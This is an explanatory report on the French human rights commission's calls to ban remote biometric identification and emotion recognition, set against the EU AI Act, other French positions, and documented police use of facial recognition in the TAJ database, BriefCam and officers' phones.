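# France's CNCDH on facial recognition, biometric identification and emotion recognition

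## The CNCDH, the technologies and the European rules at issue

The Commission nationale consultative des droits de l'homme (CNCDH) is France's national human rights institution, an independent body that advises the government and parliament. In April 2022 it called for two bans, each with narrow exceptions, on using artificial intelligence to identify people at a distance in public places by their face, voice or gait, and on using it to infer people's emotions from their bodies. The European Union was then negotiating its own rules on both uses, which became part of the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). Much of the argument depends on distinctions that the everyday phrase "facial recognition" obscures.

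### An advisory body

The CNCDH owes its existence to the jurist René Cassin, its first president. The French foreign minister created it by an order of 17 March 1947, with ten members. According to ACAT-France, a Christian anti-torture association, Cassin was preparing a 45-article draft of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights by June of that year. The CNCDH took its present name in 1989. It now has 64 members, drawn from NGOs, trade unions, the law, universities and religious communities. The United Nations accredits it with "A status", the grade for institutions that fully meet the Paris Principles, the UN's standards on independence and mandate.

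The CNCDH's opinions (*avis*), the formal texts adopted by its plenary assembly, are not binding. The government and parliament may request one. Under the CNCDH's rules of procedure, the *Règlement intérieur* (2023), its president or any member can also propose a subject, and two internal committees then decide whether to accept it. The Human Rights League (LDH) noted in *CNCDH, Défenseur des droits* (2018) that the CNCDH was increasingly taking up subjects on its own initiative. It did so for its 2022 opinion on AI. The government is not obliged to consult the CNCDH, as it acknowledged in a written answer published by the Assemblée nationale, but it recalled there that in 2009 it had said it intended to do so as often as possible.

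The CNCDH can only publish and try to persuade, but two other French bodies have stronger powers. The CNIL, the data protection authority, can inspect an organisation, order it to change what it does, and fine it. The Defender of Rights is an ombudsman and equality body with a basis in the constitution. The Défenseur des droits (2020) describes its job as defending people in their dealings with the state, fighting discrimination and overseeing the professional ethics of those who do security work.

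### From a face to a list of numbers

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image, then crops and straightens it. A neural network converts the result into a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, called a template. Developers train the network to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and different ones for photographs of strangers. To compare two faces, the software measures the distance between their templates and reports a match if it falls below a threshold that someone has to choose. Lowering the threshold makes the software less likely to match strangers but more likely to miss people it should find, sometimes just because of a bad angle or a cap.

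Authentication compares one template with one other, to check that a person is who they say they are. At a passport gate the traveller stands in front of the lens and the machine compares the face with the photograph in the passport. Identification compares a template with a whole database, to find out who someone is, and there the errors pile up. Suppose a system wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. At a passport gate that hardly matters. Put the same system over a station entrance, with 100,000 passers-by a day and a watchlist of 10,000 people, and it makes a billion comparisons, so about a thousand false matches a day. (The figures are invented, but real systems face the same multiplication.)

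EU law makes roughly the same distinction. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the AI Act's definitions, defines a remote biometric identification system as one that identifies people "without their active involvement", typically at a distance, by comparison with a reference database. This excludes passport-gate checks and phone unlocking. In the preamble to the final text, published by the Council of the EU, the legislators explained that such checks probably have a minor impact on fundamental rights compared with systems that may process the data of large numbers of people who are not actively involved. In the same preamble, "publicly accessible space" has a broad meaning that includes shops, stadiums, stations and parks, even where people need a ticket, but excludes prisons, border control, staff-only premises and anything online.

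Identification is "real-time" when the image capture, the comparison and the result all happen without a significant delay. The definition puts no number on "significant", but short delays still count as real-time, because otherwise police could escape the rule by waiting a few minutes. After-the-fact identification ("post" in the Act) uses the same technique on images that already exist. For example, a French officer might take a still from a shop's camera and search for the face in the TAJ, the criminal records database of the police and gendarmerie. The Act restricts this far less than a live scan of the shop's customers.

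Emotion recognition software uses similar data, such as face, voice or posture, to infer people's feelings or intentions, and need not establish who they are. The EU definition covers emotions such as anger, shame and amusement but excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so a device that detects that a lorry driver is tired does not legally count as emotion recognition. Nor does a program that only registers a smile or a raised voice, unless someone uses it to infer what the person feels.

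Algorithmic video surveillance (in French, VSA), which France tried out around the 2024 Olympics, uses software to analyse camera images and flag events such as a crowd surge or an abandoned bag. The software detects and tracks shapes and, unlike facial recognition, can do so without computing face templates or consulting a database of people. But both can run on the same cameras, and where the images are sharp enough, moving from VSA to facial recognition is mostly a matter of adding software. VSA may also overlap with emotion recognition. The EU definition of emotion recognition includes intentions, so it could cover a program that treats someone's gait as a sign that he is about to steal, if the program works from biometric data.

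The CNCDH was worried about such combinations before the EU had proposed a law. Its *Avis sur la proposition de loi relative à la sécurité globale* (2020), adopted unanimously on 26 November, dealt with a French security bill that would let the authorities fly camera drones for ten purposes, from preventing terrorism to managing traffic. The CNCDH argued that people might stay away from demonstrations because they could not know what would happen to the images. It saw a further danger in facial recognition, since police could match faces filmed from the air against files such as the TAJ, and "intelligent" cameras might one day pick out behaviour classed as suspicious. Ten days earlier, a government white paper had recommended trials of facial recognition in public places, and the CNCDH joined the CNIL in asking for a democratic debate first. It also regretted that nobody had consulted it,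 the CNIL or the Defender of Rights before the bill reached parliament.

The 2020 text discusses deterrence and facial recognition in separate paragraphs. The CNCDH connected them only in a footnote to its *Opinion on the impact of artificial intelligence on fundamental rights* (2022), which cites its earlier opinion for the "chilling effect" of drones that carry facial recognition software.

### The 2021 proposal and the final Article 5

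In April 2021 the European Commission proposed to ban police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. It classed after-the-fact identification as "high-risk", which meant it would be lawful but subject to obligations. It left emotion recognition largely to transparency rules, under which people exposed to it would have to be informed.

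In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and backed a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance, but it gave up the ban during a three-day negotiation in December, according to Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light*. The Act was signed on 13 June 2024 and published on 12 July, according to European Sources Online. It kept the three exceptions but changed their wording. Below, the older version follows the CNCDH's 2022 summary, and the newer one follows the online edition of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

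| Police may identify people live in order to deal with | Proposal, April 2021 | Final Article 5, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children | Targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, and search for missing persons |
| Threats | A specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack | The same threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, present or foreseeable |
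| Suspects | Detecting, locating, identifying or prosecuting a perpetrator or suspect of an offence on the European arrest warrant list | Locating or identifying a suspect of an offence in Annex II that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years |

The final text limits the exception for victims to three kinds of crime but extends it to missing adults. It also makes clear that a foreseeable threat of terrorism is enough, whereas other threats to life must be imminent.

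The exception for suspects is the broadest. Legislators based Annex II on the 32 offences listed in the 2002 arrest warrant decision, taking into account that live identification would be more relevant to some than to others, according to the preamble at artificialintelligenceact.eu. INNOQ's *Criminal Offences for Biometric Identification Exception* shows terrorism, human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children at the top of the annex. The four-year test is meant to help exclude minor offences, according to the European Commission's *Recital 33*, but it refers to the maximum sentence under national law, and a court may impose much less.

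Even when a use falls under an exception, it must meet further conditions. If police want to scan the faces in a railway station for a man they suspect of human trafficking, their country must first have passed a law that allows it. Article 5 lets each member state permit the exceptional uses wholly, partly or not at all, and set stricter rules than the Act, so a state that passes no such law keeps the full ban. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database (in an emergency they can register it later), and get permission in advance from a court or an independent authority whose decisions are binding. That body may grant permission only if objective evidence or clear indications satisfy it that the scan is necessary and proportionate, and limited to the period, area and people strictly necessary. In urgent cases, the police can start at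 once and request permission within 24 hours. If permission is refused, they must stop immediately and delete all the data and results.

Officers may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. Nobody may make a decision that harms a person's legal position based on a match alone. The police must notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority of each use, and both authorities report to the European Commission every year.

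These conditions are substantial, but they restrict whom the police may look for much more than whose faces the software processes. To find one trafficker in a station, the system has to compute a template for everyone who walks past the camera for as long as the permission lasts.

The ban covers only law enforcement, including bodies that act on behalf of the police. A supermarket that wants to recognise known shoplifters at the door is instead subject to EU data protection law. The Act does not apply to systems that states use exclusively for national security, defence or military purposes, but it does apply once the same system is also used for ordinary policing. A separate point of Article 5 forbids building or enlarging face databases by untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage, and this prohibition is not limited to the police.

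The final text is stricter than the proposal on emotion recognition, but only in two settings. Article 5 bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Freshfields attributes this choice to the imbalance of power in both settings. The ban does not cover shops or police forces that want to read emotions. Their systems are instead high-risk, like remote identification, "in so far as" other EU or national law permits them, in the words of the European Commission's *Biometrics*. ID Tech's *EU Launches Consultation on AI Act Definitions and Prohibited Uses* notes that the Act's transparency duties also cover emotion recognition.

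### What applies, and from when

Article 5 has applied since 2 February 2025, and the transparency duties since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in response to the spread of "nudification" apps, among other changes adding to Article 5 a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The new bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Article 5's points on live identification and emotion recognition remain as the legislators adopted them in 2024.

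The same regulation, in the version on EUR-Lex, moved the start of the high-risk obligations for biometric systems to 2 December 2027. The change matters considerably for after-the-fact identification, because the Act never banned it and relies on those obligations to limit it. Systems that public authorities already have in service by then have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly in the meantime.

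## What the CNCDH wants banned, and which exceptions it accepts

The CNCDH objected to the EU's lenient treatment of after-the-fact identification in its AI opinion of 7 April 2022, two years before the legislators settled the question. The plenary assembly adopted the opinion unanimously. The French original is the *Avis relatif à l'impact de l'intelligence artificielle sur les droits fondamentaux* (2022). The English translation is loose in places, and a few of the errors change the meaning.

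The CNCDH makes nineteen recommendations. Number 6 is to ban remote biometric identification in public places, and number 8 is to ban emotion recognition, each with an exception. The CNCDH opposes such identification even when it works, but its case against emotion recognition begins with doubts about whether the technology can work at all.

### Identification and anonymity

The CNCDH wants to protect people's anonymity in public places such as streets and stations, where others can see them but rarely know who they are. It agreed with the European Commission that live identification threatens privacy, can give people a "feeling of constant surveillance", and may discourage them from attending meetings and demonstrations. It added that people may also feel less free to move around.

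The CNCDH wrote of a "real or supposed" (*réelle ou supposée*) loss of anonymity, so its argument depends little on whether the software is accurate or even switched on. People who believe that the cameras along a march can identify them may stay at home even if the cameras can't. This is plausible, but the CNCDH did not estimate how many people stay at home, and cited only the preamble of the Commission's proposal and its own 2020 opinion.

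The CNCDH concluded that after-the-fact identification deters people just as much as live identification. A demonstrator has little reason to care whether police run the software during the march or a month later, so this seems right if police run it over recordings of whole crowds. It is less obviously right if they start from a still of one suspect, because the software then only needs to compute a template for that face, and the rest of the crowd stays anonymous. The CNCDH did not distinguish between the two cases.

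The CNCDH also complained that the proposal's ban did not cover preventive uses, but this complaint looks mistaken. In the French version, the ban applied to identification *à des fins répressives*, which to a French lawyer suggests punishing offences already committed. The CNCDH thought the danger at least as great when police scan faces to prevent disorder. However, *fins répressives* was the translators' phrase for "law enforcement", which the proposal defined to include preventing offences and threats to public security.

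Its complaint about the exception for suspects is much stronger. That exception let in more than thirty offences, and in a footnote the CNCDH picked out some of them, such as trafficking in endangered plants, hormones or stolen vehicles, forging official documents, and helping someone to stay in a country illegally. With a list like that, police in a large city could nearly always find a suspect to justify a scan. The CNCDH concluded that the exception robbed the ban of much of its effect. (It did not mention that the offence also had to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years. In France simple theft meets that threshold, so the condition would not have excluded much.)

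### A test for interferences, and a ban that is stricter

The CNCDH wondered how the Commission had chosen which uses to ban, since the proposal gave little indication. For its own method it borrowed the "triple test" of the European Court of Human Rights, which France's Constitutional Council and Council of State also use. An interference with a freedom has to be appropriate, meaning relevant to a legitimate aim. It has to be necessary, so it must go no further than the aim requires, and there must be no gentler means of getting there. And it has to be proportionate: the burdens it creates must not outweigh the result. (In the English version the burdens, *charges*, have become "workload", as if the test were about how busy the police are.)

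*Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026), by the digital-rights campaign group La Quadrature du Net, says that by early November 2026 the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, had announced that the authorities would use facial recognition to identify people taking part in a protest movement. If that means everyone who took part, the plan fails the test at the outset, because joining a lawful demonstration is not an offence and identifying the participants is not a legitimate aim.

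Suppose instead that police are looking for a man who set fire to a car during a march, and they have a still of him from a shop camera. Comparing that still with the TAJ, the police records database, is appropriate if the picture is sharp and he may already have a record, but it is probably useless if he wore a mask. It is necessary only if detectives cannot find him by less intrusive means, such as through a witness who knows him. Whether it is proportionate depends on how they search. Checking a single still affects hardly anyone else, but running the software over eight hours of footage with 50,000 marchers in it affects people whom nobody suspects, some of whom may stay away from the next march.

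So the narrow search could pass the test, but Recommendation 6 would forbid it because the car has already burned and there is no threat left to prevent. The CNCDH does not explain why its ban is stricter than the test in the paragraph that follows. One possible reason is that people decide whether to march before any judge has considered a search, so only a rule they know in advance can reassure them. But under the ban, police will fail to solve some crimes that a search would have solved.

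### Emotion recognition

The CNCDH wrote that emotion recognition assumes that facial expressions or other bodily signs reveal what people feel, and that this assumption has no scientific standing. (The English version has the milder "not very scientific".) It cited no psychologists and relied mainly on the CAHAI, the Council of Europe's committee on AI, which saw no solid evidence that anyone can "read" emotions or a state of mind from a face or other biometric data.

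*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the best-known review of the research on facial expressions, supports most of this. The review, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But expressions vary a great deal between cultures, situations, and people in the same situation, and a scowl often has nothing to do with anger. Barrett has said that people scowl, on average, less than 30% of the time when they are angry. Software that equated scowling with anger would then miss more than two angry people in three, and would also flag people who were just concentrating.

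So the CAHAI's verdict is a little too sweeping. Faces do carry some signal, but it is much too weak to judge an individual by. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), by Alan Cowen and colleagues, found more regularity. The researchers used a neural network to classify faces in six million videos from 144 countries, and similar expressions appeared in similar situations in most of the world. But they had no record of what the people in the videos felt, and an employer could not use such averages to tell whether a candidate on screen is nervous. Barrett's review is also about faces, while the CNCDH's claim extends to voices, posture and the rest of the body, which need separate evidence.

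If weak science were the only objection, the case for a ban would lapse once the software improved. The CNCDH acknowledged that better design might fix poor performance, but wrote that the technology may still be "inappropriate". It made this point in half a sentence and did not explain it. Accurate emotion recognition would presumably be worse in one way, because it could reveal fears that a job applicant chose not to discuss but could not easily keep from showing on her face.

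The EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, had already proposed a ban in June 2021, with exceptions for well-defined cases such as health and research. The CNCDH chose a different exception, for uses that strengthen people's autonomy or, more broadly, make their fundamental rights effective. It had in mind learning activities for people with disabilities and companion robots for the elderly.

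Software that scores job interviews shows what the exception is meant to keep out. The employer films the candidate and the program rates, say, her enthusiasm. She cannot refuse without risking the job, she probably never sees the score, and if it is wrong she bears the cost. (HireVue, an American company that sold such software, dropped facial analysis from its assessments by early 2021.)

A learning aid is meant to help the person who uses it. In 2019, Catalin Voss and colleagues published a randomised trial of one such aid with 71 autistic children in *JAMA Pediatrics*. Some of the children wore glasses with a camera, and an app told them which emotion the face in front of them seemed to show. They improved more on a standard measure of social skills than the children who had only their usual therapy. A wrong label does such a child much less harm than a wrong score does a job applicant.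 Still, the aid depends on the same unreliable link between faces and feelings, and could teach a child that a scowl means anger. It also analyses the faces of people who may not have agreed to it. The CNCDH conceded that the technology is approximate but did not discuss those people.

In *Les technologies biométriques* (2023), the Defender of Rights (Défenseur des droits) asked for a law banning, without exception, the use of tools for the biometric assessment of emotions. It gave the "supposed" analysis of a job candidate's emotions as an example of what such technologies do.

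The CNCDH's wording leaves the scope of its recommendation on emotion recognition unclear. Paragraph 26 introduces the subject as emotion recognition "in support of a selection process", which suggests recruitment or admissions. Recommendation 8 has no such limit and would also cover a shop that studies its customers' moods. The broad reading is better because the reasoning between the two passages is general.

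The other, more awkward discrepancy is in what an exception requires. Under paragraph 32, the ban applies unless someone can demonstrate that the technology is able to strengthen autonomy or rights. Under Recommendation 8, the technology only has to aim to (*visent à*) do so. A company selling interview software could say that it aims to protect candidates from prejudiced interviewers, and so to make their right to equal treatment effective. That might be enough under the recommendation, but under paragraph 32 the company would have to demonstrate that the software can do this.

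### How the identification ban changed between 2022 and 2024

In paragraph 24 of its 2022 opinion, the CNCDH accepted two exceptions as legitimate, targeted searches for potential victims and the prevention of serious and imminent threats. Recommendation 6, which comes right after, includes only the exception for threats. Police could rely on that exception to search for a child who vanished an hour ago and may be in mortal danger, but it would be harder to apply to a trafficking victim they have been seeking for six months.

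The CNCDH also widened the exception for threats to include those against installations "of vital importance", a term French law uses for sites such as power stations. The Commission had mentioned only threats to people and terrorist attacks. The CNCDH's press release, *Intelligence artificielle et droits humains* (2022), mentions no exceptions to either ban.

In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, the CNCDH joined a call that went further. Equinet and ENNHRI (2023), the European networks of equality bodies and of human rights institutions, issued a joint statement on behalf of more than 60 national authorities. They objected to the exemptions negotiators were considering for live surveillance in public places, emotion recognition and sorting people into groups by their biometric data. They called these exemptions disproportionate and said there was no compelling evidence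 that such uses helped public order or national security. The networks gave priority to the risk of discrimination, whereas the CNCDH had based its argument on anonymity.

The Defender of Rights and the CNCDH drew four demands from the joint statement for a French audience, and the consumer association Indecosa republished them in *Defenseur des droits et Intelligence Artificielle* (2023). The first demand was to ban predictive policing and systems that identify people in public places, categorise them or "recognise" their emotions. It included no exceptions and was not limited to live identification. Strictly speaking, the CNCDH was now opposing exceptions it had accepted the year before, though that may just be because the lobbying text was brief. The negotiators reached a provisional deal on 9 December, less than three weeks after the joint statement, according to the Council of the EU's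 *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023).

The CNCDH returned to the subject in its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* of 20 June 2024, a week after the Act was signed. It judged that the final text had narrowed some of the exceptions but still left wide scope for using the technology. It said it was renewing its earlier recommendation, but the new one was not quite the same.

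| Text | Identification to ban | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 opinion, paragraph 24 | Any remote identification | Targeted searches for victims; serious and imminent threats to people or vital installations |
| 2022 opinion, Recommendation 6 | Any remote identification | The same threats, if use is strictly necessary, appropriate and proportionate |
| French demands, November 2023 | Any identification in public places | None named |
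| 2024 opinion, paragraph 33 | Any remote identification | The same threats, as the "only exception" |
| 2024 opinion, Recommendation 4 | Real-time remote identification | The same threats, as the "only exception" |

Recommendation 4 asks for a ban only on "real-time" identification, which leaves out after-the-fact identification, although the CNCDH said in 2022 that this deters people just as much. The CNCDH does not explain the change in its 2024 opinion. Early in that opinion, it describes its 2022 position as a call for "very strict" regulation of any real-time use, although that position was a ban. The most likely explanation is careless drafting, in which the CNCDH adopted the Act's vocabulary. But a minister who read only the recommendations could fairly conclude that the CNCDH no longer asks for a ban on searching recorded footage.

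The CNCDH's position on victims is a little clearer. Recommendation 6 leaves them out, which could be an oversight, but the CNCDH left them out again twice in 2024, when it wrote of an "only exception". It has not said whether it wants to stop police from scanning a station for a kidnapped woman unless they can show that her life or safety is in imminent danger.

### What the AI Act gave

The CNCDH got a ban in principle on live identification by police, but the exception it most disliked, the one for suspects, remained in a narrower form. The exception for victims, which the CNCDH had accepted in 2022, at least in its reasoning, also remained.

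Outside that area it got much less, since Recommendation 6 would also bind private users such as supermarkets and cover after-the-fact identification.

The AI Act's narrower ban on emotion recognition covers using it to score job interviews, because the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 count recruitment as part of the workplace. Recommendation 8 would also ban police and shops from using it. The Act is stricter than the CNCDH on emotion-reading aids that help disabled pupils learn. The CNCDH would allow them, but the Act forbids them in schools unless they serve a medical or safety purpose.

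France could still adopt most of the identification ban by itself. It can decline to authorise live identification, and Article 26 of the Act allows member states to set stricter rules for after-the-fact identification.

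## Other French positions on facial recognition

Most French parliamentarians who have studied facial recognition have wanted to test it under a new law, which the CNCDH's proposed ban would largely prevent. The CNIL, the data protection authority, leaves the choice to parliament. La Quadrature du Net opposes all facial recognition, however well regulated.

### Trials within red lines

On 10 May 2022, a month after the CNCDH's AI opinion, three senators from the right, the centre and the left published 30 proposals on biometric recognition after hearing nearly 120 people. In *La reconnaissance faciale et ses risques*, Daubresse, de Belenet and Durain (2022) argued that the debate needs results from real trials, because citizens can hardly judge such a complex and fast-changing technology in theory. They also thought that doing nothing would have consequences. People already unlock phones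 and open bank accounts with their faces, and without a law the technology would become ordinary before there had been a collective decision about where to allow it.

The trials would be subject to four prohibitions, which would bind companies as well as the state. In the official summary, *La reconnaissance biométrique dans l’espace public* (2022), the senators ruled out social scoring, emotion analysis, live biometric surveillance of public places, and sorting people by ethnic origin, sex or sexual orientation. They would allow emotion analysis only for health or scientific research, which makes their ban much wider than the one later included in the AI Act. They wanted a few exceptions for the security forces to use live surveillance, but insisted that the ban apply at demonstrations and near places of worship.

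Under those exceptions, police could follow someone who had just committed a serious offence, or search a limited area for a wanted offender or for a person whose disappearance gave cause for alarm. The senators suggested restricting this to crimes that threaten or harm people physically. The authorities could also scan faces at a major event or sensitive site facing a possible terrorist threat, and the intelligence services could do so when national security faced imminent danger. Companies could not identify anyone, live or afterwards, though they could check the faces of people who consented. The trial law would expire after three years, so the government would have to return to parliament with evidence. A committee of scientists and ethics specialists would publish its evaluations of the trial.

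The senators thus accepted live searches for suspects, which the CNCDH disliked most, and relied on tight limits and prior permission to keep them rare. A magistrate would authorise scans in criminal investigations, but the permission requirement looks weak for major events, where the prefect, the government's local representative, would decide. The AI Act has since ruled out authorisation by a prefect, because it requires permission from a court or an independent authority.

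Daubresse and de Belenet turned the proposals into a bill, which the Senate adopted in June 2023. The National Assembly had not passed it when President Macron dissolved the chamber a year later. Some in the Assembly also supported trials. In *Les enjeux de l’utilisation d’images de sécurité dans le domaine public*, Gosselin and Latombe (2023) wrote that failing to regulate is already a choice, and wanted a legal framework for testing facial recognition in very limited cases.

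In May 2025, the government launched a working group aimed at legalising live facial recognition, with justice minister Gérald Darmanin pressing the issue, according to the introduction to Tréguer's op-ed *In France, the eternal return of facial recognition*.

Darmanin's next announcement came after protests about the cost of living turned into rioting and looting over the weekend of 17 October 2026. He said facial recognition would help compare a police database of mugshots with pictures posted on social media, according to the AFP report in The Korea Times, *How are French police identifying looters?* (2026). La Quadrature du Net describes the purpose more broadly, as identifying participants in the movement. Catching rioters and looters, the purpose in AFP's account, is a legitimate aim, but the software cannot tell a looter from a bystander in the same video.

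The senators' red line would not have stopped this, because it protects demonstrators from live scanning but not from a search that starts with a video posted that evening.

### The CNIL and the missing law

The CNIL called for an urgent democratic debate in 2018, and in November 2019 it published a paper on the technical, legal and ethical issues. It asked for red lines to be set before any trial, and warned that trials must not have the purpose or effect of accustoming people to intrusive surveillance. The senators' plan does not fully address this risk, because after three years of scans at stations and stadiums, many people would probably be used to them, whatever the evaluators found.

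Because the CNIL has to enforce existing law, it looks at what the software does in each case. Police may process biometric data to identify someone only if this is absolutely necessary, has suitable safeguards and has a basis in law. The CNIL therefore distinguishes live analysis from the analysis of recordings, and software that uses biometric data from software that does not. In *Utilisation de BriefCam et d’autres logiciels d’analyse vidéo par l’État* (2024), it explained that investigators may use software to search recordings for a car, an object or a person who fits a description, if a magistrate authorises it in that case. But parliament has not authorised the use of biometric data to identify people in public places.

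An advantage of this position is that the CNIL can act on it now. It also leaves a major social choice to elected politicians, but gives them little guidance on what to choose. A careful law on live searches would remove the CNIL's main legal objection, but not the objections of the CNCDH and La Quadrature.

### Outright prohibition

La Quadrature du Net wants neither a better legal framework nor better-designed software. In its March 2026 brochure, it places facial recognition in a long history of measuring bodies to control them. Slave traders marked Africans to assign them a value and hold them as property. In 1883 Alphonse Bertillon of the Paris police proposed a system for recognising people already on file from body measurements and detailed descriptions of their faces. Photography made such files more useful, and the authorities used these techniques against anarchists and colonised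 people. From 1912, people with no fixed home had to carry a booklet with their measurements. Foreigners later had to carry residence cards, and the Vichy government extended identity cards to all citizens.

In this account, facial recognition is the next step because a machine can read a face like a barcode without the person noticing. People would be under a permanent identity check because they can't leave their faces at home as they can their papers. Tréguer, whose op-ed La Quadrature published, considers the technology incompatible with democratic forms of life. La Quadrature also dismisses the use of facial recognition at airport gates and for unlocking phones, which it considers unnecessary and a way to introduce other uses.

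The history shows that a state can build an identification scheme for a group with few defenders and later extend it to everyone, but not that this always happens. France made its identity card optional in 1955, so democracies can sometimes rein in such schemes. A total ban would also leave some missing people unfound and some violent offenders free.

Much therefore depends on whether rules can limit facial recognition to the uses legislators intend. French police have been searching by face for years, which provides some evidence on this question.

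### How a TAJ search works

When an investigator submits a still of a robber's face to the TAJ, the software returns the closest matches among the photographs on file. The investigator then has to judge whether any of them shows the robber.

In *Utilisation illégale de la reconnaissance faciale et fichage de la population*, a written question to the interior minister in April 2026, the MP Bénard said the TAJ contains about 17 million records on people implicated in investigations, records on 48 million victims, and about 9 million front-facing portraits. The portrait figure comes from an interior ministry document seen by the investigative outlet Disclose. Even at one false match per million comparisons, each search of those portraits would wrongly match about nine people. If the person police are looking for has no photograph in the file, every match would be wrong. Those wrongly matched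 may include people who passed through a police station but were never prosecuted, as La Quadrature du Net points out in *Censure et surveillance partout, justice nulle part* (2026).

Facial recognition in the TAJ has a thin legal basis, a 2012 decree that lists the data the file may contain, including front-facing photographs with technical features that make facial recognition possible. La Quadrature du Net objects that no text specifies who may use the software, in what situation or under what control. However, data protection law accepts a regulation as well as a statute as a legal basis, and in April 2022 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, rejected the group's challenge to facial recognition in the TAJ. General rules on access to the file also apply. In *Reconnaissance faciale*, another MP, Léaument, says that only specially authorised officers may search the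 file by face, in criminal investigations and under judicial control.

Police and gendarmes made 375,000 such searches in 2019 and nearly a million in 2024. These figures also come from a ministry document that Disclose obtained and Bénard relayed, not from published statistics. The 2024 total amounts to more than 2,500 searches a day, which a magistrate can hardly examine closely. In 2023, Gosselin and Latombe had already warned that massive use of the TAJ was weakening its legal safeguards.

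### BriefCam and searches through video

Investigators can also search hours of video for one face, which affects everyone in the footage. The CNIL dealt with this kind of search in the BriefCam affair.

BriefCam is an Israeli video-analysis company whose software French police have used since 2015. The senators wanted European software partly because they distrusted tools whose origins France could not check. Disclose reported on BriefCam on 14 November 2023, and the CNIL decided the next day to inspect the interior ministry. It set out its findings a year later in a formal notice to the ministry, *Décision n° MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024*. BriefCam had added facial recognition in a 2022 update, although the ministry had not asked for it. In February 2023, the head of the national police reminded officers that they must not use any such function.

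Gendarmes told the inspectors that they had used the tool once, during the riots of summer 2023. They played down what it did, saying it compared people's general appearance and even accepted a photograph taken from behind. But a ministry document indicated that they had used it to look for a person in a video by facial recognition, and the CNIL found this use illegal.

The CNIL also found that services had used video-analysis software for years without declaring it or first assessing the risks. The national police filed their declaration eight years late. The CNIL ordered the ministry to supply the missing documents and to remove or disable the facial recognition function. It could not fine the ministry because French law exempts the state's own data processing from CNIL fines.

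*Les forces de l'ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026), in the journal La Brèche, refers to eight years of illegal use of BriefCam's "facial recognition software". That goes beyond the CNIL's findings. The eight years relate to undeclared video analysis, and the CNIL learned of only one search by face. However, the CNIL depended heavily on what the services told it, and the gendarmes had uninstalled their equipment in March 2024, two months before the inspectors came.

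Darmanin's plan for social media could involve either kind of search. Investigators could submit stills from TikTok to the TAJ, a kind of search they already run on a huge scale. They could also run mugshots through a large collection of videos, but this would need a new legal basis because the CNIL found it illegal in 2024.

Filankembo (2026), in *La police française utilise une puissante IA pour retrouver facilement les pilleurs*, reported that police were using Système V, the state's own video-analysis software, to find the looters of 17 October. The software can search thousands of hours of footage for matches to a typed description, so police may not need to search the videos by face. The CNIL had told the ministry to keep biometric functions out of Système V. But an investigator could presumably use it to find a man by his red jacket, take a still of his face and submit that to the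 TAJ.

### Searches from officers' phones

Police and gendarmes carry work phones called NEO, which let them consult the TAJ in the street. In March 2026, Disclose reported that officers were using the phones to identify people by their faces during ordinary identity checks. One of its witnesses was Ahmed, an 18-year-old apprentice pastry cook whom police stopped in Marseille in April 2025. In La Brèche's retelling, the officers photographed him and did not need his papers. They let him go once they saw that he had legal residence.

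The interior ministry had forbidden this in an instruction of 4 February 2022. The police inspectorate wrote in its report for 2023 that officers very often used the TAJ during street checks, and feared that the phones would lead to more unjustified consultations. (The passages that Bénard quotes concern the file in general, not just searches by face.)

In April 2026 the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, said that the practice was illegal and that officers had been told to stop. Disclose published a second investigation on 7 July. Léaument cites a video from it, shot in Paris on 19 May, that appears to show an officer photographing someone and comparing the picture with the TAJ on the spot. Several officers said they did this every day, and some had received no recent order to stop. By their account, the main targets were young people from poor neighbourhoods, people who looked foreign or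 belonged to visible minorities, and environmental or left-wing activists. One young woman reportedly spent weeks in immigration detention because the authorities mistook her for someone else.

The ministry told La Brèche that after-the-fact facial recognition in the TAJ is allowed and that it regularly reminds officers of the rules. "After-the-fact" is an odd description of these phone searches, because officers get the result while the person is still with them. Daubresse and colleagues defined identification as live when officers can use the result immediately to check the person concerned, which fits these searches well.

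No one knows how many of the million searches took place during identity checks. The ministry could investigate, since the system records which officer made each search and keeps the record for three years. The CNIL has begun inspecting how officers use NEO, according to Disclose journalist Ariane Lavrilleux.

Supporters of a trial law can reply that these abuses arose under a single line in a decree, and that a statute with outside evaluation would work better. They may be right, but officers ignored the rule on identity checks even though it was clear and the system logged their searches. This supports La Quadrature's distrust of safeguards. It is weaker support for a total ban, because the ministry could remove facial recognition from phones and keep it for investigators at their desks. The CNIL made a similar demand about BriefCam when it told the ministry to remove or disable the function,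 not just forbid it.

The table applies the four positions to particular cases. Answers marked "Inferred" follow from a general position rather than a statement about that kind of case. The CNIL's column gives its interpretation of the law. The robbery in the table is a violent one.

| Case | CNCDH | Daubresse and colleagues | CNIL | La Quadrature du Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live search for a missing child | Allowed if the child is in serious and imminent danger (inferred) | Allowed in a limited area and period, with a magistrate's permission | Illegal unless parliament authorises it (inferred) | Banned |
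| Live search for a robbery suspect | Banned, unless he poses a serious and imminent threat | Allowed on the same conditions (inferred) | Illegal unless parliament authorises it (inferred) | Banned |
| TAJ search for the robber the next day | Banned under the 2022 recommendation, but outside the one of 2024 (inferred) | Allowed in a criminal investigation | Legal in a criminal investigation if absolutely necessary (inferred) | Banned |
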